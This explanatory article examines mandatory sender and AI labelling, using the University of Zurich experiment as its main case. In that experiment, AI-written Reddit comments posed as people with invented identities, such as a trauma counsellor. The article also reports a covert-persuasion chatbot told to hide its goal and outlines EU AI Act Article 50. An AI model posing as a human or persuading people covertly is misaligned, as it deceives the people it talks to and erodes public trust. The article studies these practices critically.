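# Mandatory sender labelling for AI-generated and government-sent messages

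## What sender labelling is and what it is meant to prevent

Sender labelling means attaching a notice to a message to identify who or what sent it. The notice may disclose only that an AI system wrote the text or is conducting the conversation, or it may name the person, company or government responsible. Some proposals would require both. Labelling becomes mandatory when a law, a regulator or a platform requires it. Its supporters want it mainly as a defence against manipulation by AI systems, by governments, or by governments using AI systems. People judge an argument partly by who is making it, so a sender who can hide or invent an identity can gain trust that they would not get under their real one.

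In a recent case of such hiding, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. The comments appeared in r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million users where people state an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft write-up, describes the procedure. Software selected new posts that it could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's last hundred posts and comments. The third used a model that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas.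 The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, a further model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

Published counts of the comments differ. The draft reports replies to 1,061 posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the forum's moderators later released. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft reports that 17 and 18 percent of comments in the first two treatments won a delta and 9 percent in the third, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. Those rates are based on only 478 posts, because the team excluded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, so they are a weak measure of the models' persuasiveness.

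The accounts also claimed invented identities and experiences. The CMV Mod Team (2025) first told the forum about the accounts on 26 April 2025 in an announcement, *META*, which listed among their personas a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and checked a sample of its decisions by hand. They found that 43 percent of the comments contained a first-person claim to some identity or experience.

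According to the draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment, so it seems to have caught fake accounts without learning who ran them.

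The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reported that users who found out about the experiment called it "violating" and "infuriating". The moderators, whose rules forbid undisclosed AI content, called their forum a "decidedly human space" and complained to the university. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quoted a post in which Lee called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts. The university formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks minimal. The researchers eventually apologised and dropped their plan to publish.

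The bots also harmed people who had never encountered them. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Labelling rules therefore need to protect both the reader whom a message deceives and the general expectation that a stranger's account of himself is worth listening to.

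The team said in its defence that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". This could mean that a label would have made the AI less persuasive, or only that the moderators would have banned the accounts, since they say they would have refused permission if asked. Nobody tested a labelled version, so the episode doesn't show how a label would have affected the deltas.

### Four facts a label can disclose

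A label on those comments could have stated that a machine wrote them, who sent them, who paid for them, or what they were for. Proposals for labelling often fail to distinguish between these kinds of information, though they can be separated quite easily in the Zurich case.

An AI-identity label says only that an AI system wrote the content or is conducting the conversation. The forum's own rule required this label. It would have undercut the bots' invented biographies, since a language model has never worked in a shelter or been fifteen years old, but readers would have had to draw that conclusion themselves. The software developer Simon Willison was reminded of the bots that Meta, Facebook's owner, had released into Facebook groups. Their posts were clearly labelled as Meta AI, yet one of them told parents that it had a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. Jaidka and Ahmed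 argue that disclosure rules alone cannot deal with systems that gain credibility by claiming human experience and citing sources confidently, and that independent auditors should examine how the systems do this. Their evidence comes entirely from unlabelled comments, so it shows how much false standing the bots claimed, but not how much of it a label would have removed.

It can be hard to decide whom a sender label, or source attribution, should name. "University of Zurich" would be the obvious label for one study, but in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. On that account, a label naming the university would have been false. The Zurich data protection commissioner did not know whether the university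 or private individuals had run the project, and had to settle that before she could decide whom to investigate. The researchers withheld their names, one of them citing death threats.

Neither the draft nor the moderators' announcement names a funder. That may be a minor omission in an academic study, but in a political campaign the sponsor can matter more than the sender. The account that posts the message may belong to a firm hired for a month, and readers would learn almost nothing from the firm's name.

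The purpose of a message is the hardest thing to put on a label. Intent disclosure would mean stating what the message or chatbot is meant to make the reader believe or do. On r/changemyview, every direct reply to a post has to challenge the author's view, so readers could tell that the replies were meant to persuade them, but not why. The official reason also differed by audience. The ethics committee had reviewed the study as part of a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), while the draft presents it as a test of persuasive power.

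Purpose can also stay hidden when the tool is obvious. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chatbot that, for some of them, had instructions to argue quietly against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. They knew that they were using a chatbot. An AI-identity label would have told them nothing new, and a statement of intent would have told them everything. (The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation, so secrecy is not always the stronger tactic.)

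### Claims, checks and records

A sender label is a claim that anyone can type, so it can be false. The Zurich accounts already carried some sender information, a user name and often a life story, and it was false.

Authentication is a technical check that a message comes from the sender it names. For example, a mail server can test the cryptographic signature on an email against a key that the sender's domain has published. A pass shows that the message came from that domain, but not that a human wrote it or that its contents are true. The check works against spoofing, which is making a message appear to come from someone who did not send it, because a spoofed message names a real sender whose key the server can look up. It is much less effective against an invented person, such as the trauma counsellor in the Zurich comments, because there is no real sender whose signature could be missing.

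The moderators faced a small version of the problem when the researchers wrote to them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* described the team as people "who say they are from the University of Zurich". Their affiliation was only a claim until the university confirmed that its committee had reviewed the project.

Provenance data is a machine-readable record of how a file was made and with what tool. A camera or an image generator can attach it when it creates the file, but plain text pasted into a comment box normally carries no such record. The Zurich team generated its comments with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and its own trained variant of GPT-4o. The released archive does not show which model wrote which comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could only analyse the collection as a whole. A watermark is a statistical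 or visual signal hidden in the AI output itself, which lets software recognise the output later without a separate record.

Even perfect provenance data can leave the sender unknown, because it may prove which image generator made a file without recording who used it. A message written by a machine can also pass authentication. A law that requires only a label therefore depends on senders being honest, or on someone being able to catch those who aren't.

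### Where the proposal came from

*Turing's Red Flag*, a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, was an early call for AI labels. Its title refers to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any motor vehicle. Walsh thought the act too restrictive but agreed that the public should be warned while it gets used to a new technology. Under his proposed "Turing Red Flag law", designers should build autonomous systems so that people are unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and the systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. He had in mind driverless cars, online poker and voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, which replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status when he asked whether it was a computer.

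Walsh's law would require disclosure of the tool but not of the sender, sponsor or purpose. He admitted that it also fits written messages awkwardly. Text generators are typically neither autonomous nor interactive, so a narrow reading would exempt them. He left computer-written news reports in a "grey area", though he said he would personally like to know when a computer had written one. The Zurich comments fall in the same area, because the accounts were semi-automated and the researchers say they read every comment before it appeared. A lawyer could argue that this human review put the comments outside the law altogether.

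In *The New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the law professor Frank Pasquale proposes four rules for the people who build robots and AI systems. The second forbids systems that "counterfeit humanity", which covers the tool. The fourth requires every system to indicate the identity of its creators, controllers and owners, which covers the sender. His reason, given in The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), is that corporations are already hard to hold responsible, and robots that nobody can trace to a person or company would make this worse. If someone hacks a system and disables the constraints its creator built in, responsibility passes to the hacker.

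Pasquale's fourth rule would have required a Zurich comment to name both the company that made the model and the researchers, which is far more than Walsh's proposal would have revealed. The rule would still miss many sponsors, because a client who hires a firm to run the firm's own chatbots may not formally be their creator, controller or owner. It also does not require disclosure of the purpose.

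The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the angriest case in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces in part. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to ban both making them and passing them along. He argued that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that people surrounded by counterfeits will either let the counterfeits persuade them or stop paying attention, giving control to the systems' owners in both cases. To avoid relying on the sender's word, he wanted developers to build watermarks into AI output, and phones, computers and televisions to carry software that interrupts a fake with a warning. He compared this to the pattern on banknotes that protects them against copying, and wanted severe penalties for anyone who disabled the watermarks.

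Dennett's proposal uses a watermark and a detector to provide an AI-identity label. The warning on the reader's screen would disclose the tool but would not name anyone. Dennett also wanted makers to be liable for misuse of their products, which might help a court identify a company. The banknote comparison fits pictures better than prose. The median Zurich comment was 226 words long, which leaves little room for a hidden pattern.

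A reader would not have learned from any of the three who paid for a message or what it was for. All three are meant to address machines passing as people, and disclosing the tool is the right approach to that problem. It is poorly suited to exposing a government that wants to hide its involvement.

### Why governments are a separate case

A ministry can send its message through a conduit, such as a broadcaster, a contractor, a popular video maker or anyone else who will pass it on to the intended audience. The reader then sees the conduit's name, which is accurate but incomplete. An AI label does not fill the gap, because it applies only if a chatbot wrote the text, and even then it does not identify the ministry. Only source attribution that names the original sender does that. This is roughly the idea behind the ban in US appropriations law on "covert propaganda", agency material whose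 audience cannot tell that the agency is its source.

Governments also write the labelling rules and employ the people who enforce them. In the Reddit affair, outsiders had power over the research team. Moderators could lock the comments and tell the users, and Reddit could ban the accounts. The university's ethics committee had less power. In April 2024 it had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding and the team did neither. A government subject only to its own labelling law is in much the same position as the team was with the committee, unless a court, an auditor or a legislature can act against it. It can exempt its own agencies, or pursue an opponent's unlabelled message and overlook an ally's. A rule that requires every sender to give a name will also give the government the names of its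 critics.

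## How a label should help in theory, and what a missing label tells the reader

Supporters of labelling argue, roughly, that readers judge a message partly by its source but often cannot work out the source from the message itself. Under this argument, a label tells them the source, and they then trust the message less, or resist it, if the source gives them reason to. Each step holds only in some settings.

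A label should matter more for testimony than for argument, because it makes sense to rely on the source when the content is impossible to check. A Reddit user cannot verify a stranger's account of working as a trauma counsellor, so its credibility depends almost entirely on who the stranger is. An argument that the reader can follow from start to finish is just as good from a machine as from a professor. Most persuasive messages, however, mix testimony and argument.

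Readers' ability to infer the source varies even more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot promoting a policy for a campaign. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, including the group that saw no label. Almost 30 percent of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing one. An AI-identity label gave participants almost no new information, and it did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The same label would have given r/changemyview users new information, since none of them reported suspecting the Zurich bots.

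Advertising researchers found a similar pattern for sponsors. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) showed people a Facebook advert posted by either a celebrity or the brand itself, with or without the label "Sponsored". The label made people more alert to advertising only when a celebrity had posted the advert. People already know why a brand praises its own product, but a celebrity might simply like it, and people tend to assume that others mean what they say even when they are paid to say it. A video maker paid by a ministry is in much the same position as the celebrity. If the pattern carries over to governments, naming the ministry should matter most when it speaks through somebody else and hardly at all when the message is on its own letterhead.

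Readers also have to notice the label. *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed 21 studies of sponsorship disclosures and concluded that few people noticed them, although those who did became more alert to the persuasion. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, objects to visible labels partly because they depend on the recipient's perception and motivation, and because too many labels can overload people.

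### Persuasion knowledge and reactance

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives the standard account of what readers then do. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. People can apply this "persuasion knowledge" only when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. That realisation changes what the message means to them. A neighbour's praise for a new bridge sounds like an opinion until you learn that the transport ministry pays him, and then it sounds like a tactic.

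Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, pooled 61 papers to test this chain of effects. They separated recognising that content is sponsored from understanding that it is meant to persuade. Disclosure increased both, along with resistance, and lowered credibility and people's opinion of the brand. Recognition alone only made people remember the brand better, and their evaluation changed when they understood the intent.

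This is a problem for AI-identity labels, because a reader can recognise that a machine wrote something without learning that anyone wants anything from him. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation (2026)* makes the related point that a source label gives no evidence about the item itself and only "supplies a category". The reader has to decide what that category implies.

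Reactance is another reason people resist a message. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is restricting their freedom to choose have an unpleasant urge to restore it. They may cling to their view or even move the opposite way. A reader using persuasion knowledge can notice that the sender has an interest, examine the argument and still accept it. Reactance makes people resist the message whether or not it is true, so a label that worked mainly through reactance would also turn people against an accurate flood warning from a government they dislike.

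The little evidence on AI persuasion suggests that disclosure works through persuasion knowledge. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, one group read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Compared with the group that saw only the AI label, they scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge and silently argued back more. Their anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale. The chatbot's effect on their opinions was about half as large as in the label-only group. But the researchers asked about these reactions only after measuring opinions, so they cannot show that the reactions caused the difference.

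### Deterrence: acting on the sender

A label can also deter the sender, even if every ordinary reader ignores it. A sender has a reason to hold back if they expect a journalist, a rival party, a regulator or the person whom the message defames to read the name. Deterrence can work with one attentive reader who has some power, while the argument from persuasion knowledge depends on many ordinary readers paying attention. A labelling rule can also make enforcement easier, because proving that a required name is missing or false is usually simpler than proving that a message misled people.

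The argument works only if the name is true and somebody is able and willing to hold the named sender accountable. An AI-identity label doesn't identify anyone to hold accountable, and the name of a front company is only slightly better. A foreign intelligence service may not care what a domestic regulator thinks, and a government that controls its own regulator has little to fear at home.

There is hardly any direct evidence for deterrence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had read the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, while the AI label alone had no such effect. This is a sign of public demand for punishment, but it does not show that punishment would follow. They also note that whoever runs the chatbot would write the description of its purpose and could mislead readers, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to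 audit. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat labelling backed by a penalty as a disincentive to making synthetic political recordings, which should reduce their number. They list enforcement against producers in other countries as its weak point.

An experiment on readers cannot show whether a labelling rule deters senders, because it can measure how a message changes opinions but not how many messages the rule prevented. Even if labels turn out not to weaken persuasion, naming senders might still deter them, but that claim needs its own evidence.

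### When only some senders comply

Under any real rule, only some senders comply, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to. An invented example shows how this affects what readers can infer from a label. Suppose people wrote 500 messages and AI systems wrote another 500, of which 50 are manipulative. Manipulators label 5 percent of their messages, while honest senders label 90 percent of their AI messages. Suppose also, for now, that no human message is manipulative or labelled.

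On average, 2.5 manipulative messages and 405 honest ones will carry a label, so about 0.6 percent of labelled messages are manipulative. The unlabelled messages include 47.5 manipulative ones, 45 honest AI ones and all 500 human ones, so about 8 percent of them are manipulative, compared with 5 percent of all messages. An unlabelled message is about thirteen times as likely to be manipulative as a labelled one, so a reader who treats "AI-generated" as a warning will be less careful with the riskier messages.

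The label is informative to the extent that manipulators use it at a different rate from the senders of harmless messages, who label 405 of their 950 messages, or 43 percent. A label is reassuring if manipulators label less often than that, a warning if they label more often, and uninformative if they label at the same rate. The table varies the two compliance rates.

| Manipulators label | Honest AI users label | Manipulative share of labelled messages | Manipulative share of unlabelled messages | Manipulative share of unlabelled AI messages |
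|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 51% |
| 43% | 90% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 10.0% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% | none exist |
| 5% | 20% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 12% |
| 5% | 5% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 10% |

If most honest senders comply, the AI label becomes the warning many people take it for only when manipulators comply too, presumably because someone forces them to. Even perfect compliance may not be enough. The 0 percent in the fourth row assumes that people never manipulate each other, which is false. If 50 of the 500 human messages were also manipulative, then under full compliance 10 percent of both labelled and unlabelled messages would be manipulative, and readers could learn nothing about manipulation from the label.

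The last column shows what a reader could learn with some independent way of recognising AI text. In the original example, half of the unlabelled AI messages are manipulative, so a missing label is strong evidence of manipulation if the reader knows the message should have had one. Without that knowledge, it is weaker evidence, because unlabelled messages also include those written by humans. Even if every honest AI user labelled and no manipulator did, only 9 percent of unlabelled messages would be manipulative.

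A missing name tells the reader more than a missing AI label, because human messages need a name too. Suppose all 1,000 messages had to name their sender, with the same compliance rates of 5 percent for manipulative messages and 90 percent for harmless ones. Then 95 harmless messages and 47.5 manipulative ones would lack a name, so a third of the unnamed messages would be manipulative, and a reader could sensibly ignore them all. But manipulators would respond by inventing names. If all 50 did, 5.5 percent of named messages would be manipulative, and a reader who ignored unnamed messages would miss only harmless ones. Source attribution therefore depends on authentication much more than the AI label does, since few manipulators would bother to forge a notice that a machine wrote their message.

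Readers do not seem to reason this way in practice. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the items without warnings more believable, even after researchers have explained the labelling policy. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about (2025)*, a user study of labels on AI images, participants more often believed misleading claims that came with unlabelled human-made pictures. This may be partly because readers mistake one type of label for another. *Unspectacular Feed (2026)* distinguishes process-based labels, which describe how content was made, from harm-based labels, which indicate that it could mislead. An AI-identity label is process-based, and readers who think it is harm-based will wrongly take its absence as a sign that the content is not misleading.

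### Why honest senders may stop labelling

Economists have argued that readers should be able to identify bad senders by their silence. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma (2026)* credits the argument to Grossman and Milgrom, who studied firms disclosing the quality of their products. If a seller can prove quality at no cost, the best seller will do so. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best has a reason to disclose too, and this continues until only the worst stays silent. According to *When Life Gives You AI (2026)*, this "unraveling" is often incomplete in practice.

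AI labels lack the conditions that get voluntary disclosure started, so staying silent is more comfortable for everyone involved. A human author has no easy way to prove that no machine helped, so the people with the most to gain from disclosure cannot disclose. Honest users of AI can, but they lose trust when they do, as in the 13 preregistered experiments that *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* cites.

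Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model the resulting choice for creators on a platform such as YouTube. A creator can work without AI, use it and label the result, or use it and conceal the fact. Viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction *f* of what it would otherwise be worth to them. The platform's detector is right with probability β. If it catches a creator concealing AI use, viewers reduce the content's value again by a factor *k*, and the platform may add a penalty. With no penalty, a creator who uses AI does better by labelling only if

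*f* > (1 − β) / (1 − β*k*)

Wu and colleagues' illustrations use a detector that is right 60 percent of the time and a *k* of 0.8. The threshold is then 77 percent, so creators will label only if their audience values labelled work at 77 percent or more of its unlabelled worth. A detector that was right 90 percent of the time would lower the threshold to 36 percent. With the 60 percent detector, a penalty worth 30 percent of the content's value would lower it to 42 percent.

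These creators hide their use of AI because their audience would judge them more harshly for it, not because they want to manipulate anyone, and more of them hide it when the audience is more severe. The model also gives a reason to doubt that platforms would enforce a labelling rule voluntarily. Once AI content is good enough, a platform earns most by setting the penalty to zero, because each label reduces the engagement it sells. A legislature worried about manipulation would weigh labelling against engagement differently, but it might still have to rely on the platform's detector.

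In the fifth row of the table, honest senders label only 20 percent of their AI messages. The unlabelled group then contains so many harmless messages that its manipulative share falls to 5.2 percent, barely above the average, so a missing label does little to help readers spot manipulation. If honest labelling falls below about 11 percent while manipulators stay at 5 percent, labelled messages become the riskier group. Readers who distrust the label are wrong at first, but their distrust can eventually become justified if it leads honest senders to label less.

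### The liar's dividend

The same uncertainty can help people who want to deny something true. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes (2026)*, a study of the war in Sudan, argues that ordinary people also reject accurate but unwelcome material because they assume it might be a deepfake.

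*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses in which the politician called the story misinformation. This won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent when the scandal was reported in text, but it mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the claim may leave people unsure what to believe, or may give supporters a reason to rally against the politician's opponents.

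An AI-labelling rule offers little protection against a politician who calls a genuine recording a deepfake, because the politician can add that its maker broke the law by leaving off the label. A forger might plausibly do that, so a missing label is only weak evidence that the recording is genuine. Supporters of provenance data would rather have cameras cryptographically sign genuine recordings. This makes signed recordings more credible, but it also makes unsigned ones less credible.

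Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how much signing genuine recordings increases doubt about unsigned ones. In their example, 300 of 1,000 political recordings are synthetic, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. If no camera signs its recordings, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes has a 96 percent chance of being real. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings are signed, the unsigned recordings that pass include only 66.5 genuine ones and the same 30 fakes, and the chance drops to 69 percent. They define the liar's dividend as the remaining doubt, which rises from 4 percent to 31 percent for an unsigned recording.

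They regard this as the mechanism working properly, since it penalizes not signing. A campaign can avoid the penalty by buying better cameras, but a bystander who films a beating on an old phone cannot, nor can someone whose signed video is sent through WhatsApp, which strips the signature by default. This reasoning also assumes that people adjust their beliefs to the evidence. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, politicians who denied a scandal gained support, even though belief that the scandal had happened did not consistently fall. The denial may have given some supporters an excuse to back them, and a signature on the recording would not remove that excuse.

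## What laws and bills on AI-generated messages require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the most extensive labelling law for AI-generated messages in force. Providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, and must put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must put a visible label on deepfakes and some published text.

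The article is short, and most of the practical detail comes from two later documents. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code written by independent experts and published on 10 June, covers how to mark and label content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain whom and what the article covers. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their text only 13 days before the duties began, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready.

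### Notice that a machine is talking

Under Article 50(1), a provider must design an interactive system so that people learn it is an AI no later than their first contact with it. The Commission treats a system as interactive if it and a person can respond to each other, even in a single exchange and regardless of who starts. The rule covers chatbots, voice assistants and social media bots, but not spam filters or ordinary out-of-office replies.

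The notice has to appear where people will see or hear it. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or announcing that a website uses AI somewhere. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with an AI companion. The system must also identify itself as AI when someone asks, so an evasive reply like the one Siri gave Toby Walsh would not comply.

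Providers can leave out the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. An average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt, and general awareness that chatbots exist does not count. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a customer helpdesk does not. Providers cannot use the exception if the members of the public who have access include children, elderly people or others to whom the AI is less obvious.

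In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone knew without a label that they were talking to an AI. A campaign that put the same chatbot on a public website would still need a notice. This may be reasonable, because a notice is very easy to add and the few people who are fooled may be the most vulnerable. But the law will produce many notices whose readers already know they are talking to an AI.

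The limit to "direct" interaction matters more for covert persuasion. If a customer service worker uses AI to draft a reply and then sends it, the customer is dealing with the worker, so Article 50(1) requires no notice. The Commission exempts AI output that people have properly reviewed and sent themselves. But it warns companies not to rely on a human merely being able to step in, and a service that mixes human and AI replies must identify the AI ones.

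The Zurich researchers could have claimed this exemption, since they say they reviewed every comment. They might also have qualified for a second exemption, which covers AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. A team repeating the Zurich study in the EU today might therefore not have to label anything under Article 50, though research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

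Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime are also exempt, including an AI posing as a person in an undercover investigation. Public authorities other than the police can use this exception if they have the same kind of legal authorisation. A chatbot through which the public reports crimes must still identify itself.

### AI agents that email or call other people

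An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as making a booking or negotiating a contract, so it often contacts people who never chose to deal with an AI. The Commission says providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact, and in those cases they must build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including an employee who responds on a company's behalf.

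For email, the Commission suggests an AI label at the top of the message. On a phone call, the agent should say at the start that it is an AI, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. Agents that exchange messages only with other machines need no notice, as long as the output is not meant to reach a person.

If an agent must name its principal, the AI label also identifies the source of the message. This is the closest the EU's AI rules come to requiring disclosure of who is behind a private message, but the legal basis is weak. Article 50(1) requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, and does not mention the person the system represents. The Commission derives the additional duty from the need for transparency about delegated authority and accountability. A provider fined because its agent said it was an AI but not whom it worked for could argue in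 court that the Act never required the name, and it might well win.

It is also unclear which name an agent should give. If a public relations firm runs an agent for a client, "on whose behalf" could mean the firm or the client, and only the client's name would reveal the sponsor. A dishonest operator could also give a false name. The Commission mentions that agents could prove whom they represent with electronic credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, but it expects verifiable proof only where feasible.

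### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as such. Providers must also offer a way to detect the mark. For most content, Bontcheva and colleagues require both digitally signed provenance data in the file's metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is good enough.

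Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so only a watermark can mark it. The code requires a watermark only for text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words. An ordinary text message is far below this limit, while the median Zurich comment would be above it. The Commission also exempts grammar correction and translation, but not AI-written summaries or rewriting that changes the meaning.

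Even when a message is long enough, its recipient may not be able to check for the watermark. Providers must normally offer the public a free detector, but because text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The watermark may therefore help someone investigate a campaign of AI-written messages, but it does not work as a label for recipients.

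Under the Commission's guidelines, the mark is meant to disclose how content was created, not who created it. For data protection reasons, providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The code encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company behind it and the time of generation, but does not require any of these. A compliant mark can therefore show that AI made a video without identifying the AI system or its user.

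### Visible labels on deepfakes and public-interest text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A video of an invented trauma counsellor could therefore be a deepfake even if she resembles no real person, and the deployer would have to label it whether or not they meant to deceive. A Reddit comment in which the same counsellor tells her story is not a deepfake, because the definition does not include text.

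Deployers can use an official EU icon or a similar label containing the capital letters "AI". For published text, the icon or label must appear above or near the headline, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional also need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil them.

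A separate rule covers text, but only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission defines public interest broadly, to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and the economy. It counts a text as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers can access it, which excludes private correspondence and posts in small closed groups. An AI-written email to one voter therefore needs no visible label under this rule, even if it is about an election.

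Published text needs no label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts; correcting the spelling or approving the text at a glance is not enough. The exemption ends if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. For example, a weather service must label an AI-generated storm warning that it posts without review, but a civil protection agency can leave the label off a warning that an official has reviewed and approved.

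Under this exception, if publishers follow the rule, an "AI" label on a news article means that nobody took responsibility for checking it, and an unlabelled article may still be machine-written. The Commission also expects whoever holds editorial responsibility to publish their name or function and contact details somewhere easy to find. Publishers who avoid the AI-identity label must therefore provide a weak form of source attribution, although readers may have to look for it in a website's terms and conditions. A propaganda outlet can also use the exception if it employs an editor who claims to have checked the facts, and a regulator would then have to show that the review was superficial.

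Many people involved in covert influence are not deployers. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal, non-professional capacity and spreads it on social media does not have to label it. A company that commissions an advert without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer either, nor is a broadcaster or platform that only passes the content on. The Commission only encourages these broadcasters and platforms to keep existing labels. If a client pays an agency to make a deepfake and a television channel shows it, the agency may be the only one that has to label it, and the label will not name any of the three.

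### Deadlines, fines and enforcement so far

Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking output. The other duties had no transition period, so existing chatbots needed a notice from 2 August. Content published before 2 August does not need a label, but public-interest text published after that date does, even if an AI system wrote it earlier.

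National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for EU institutions. Anyone who believes the rules were broken can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. EU institutions, bodies and agencies can be fined up to €750,000.

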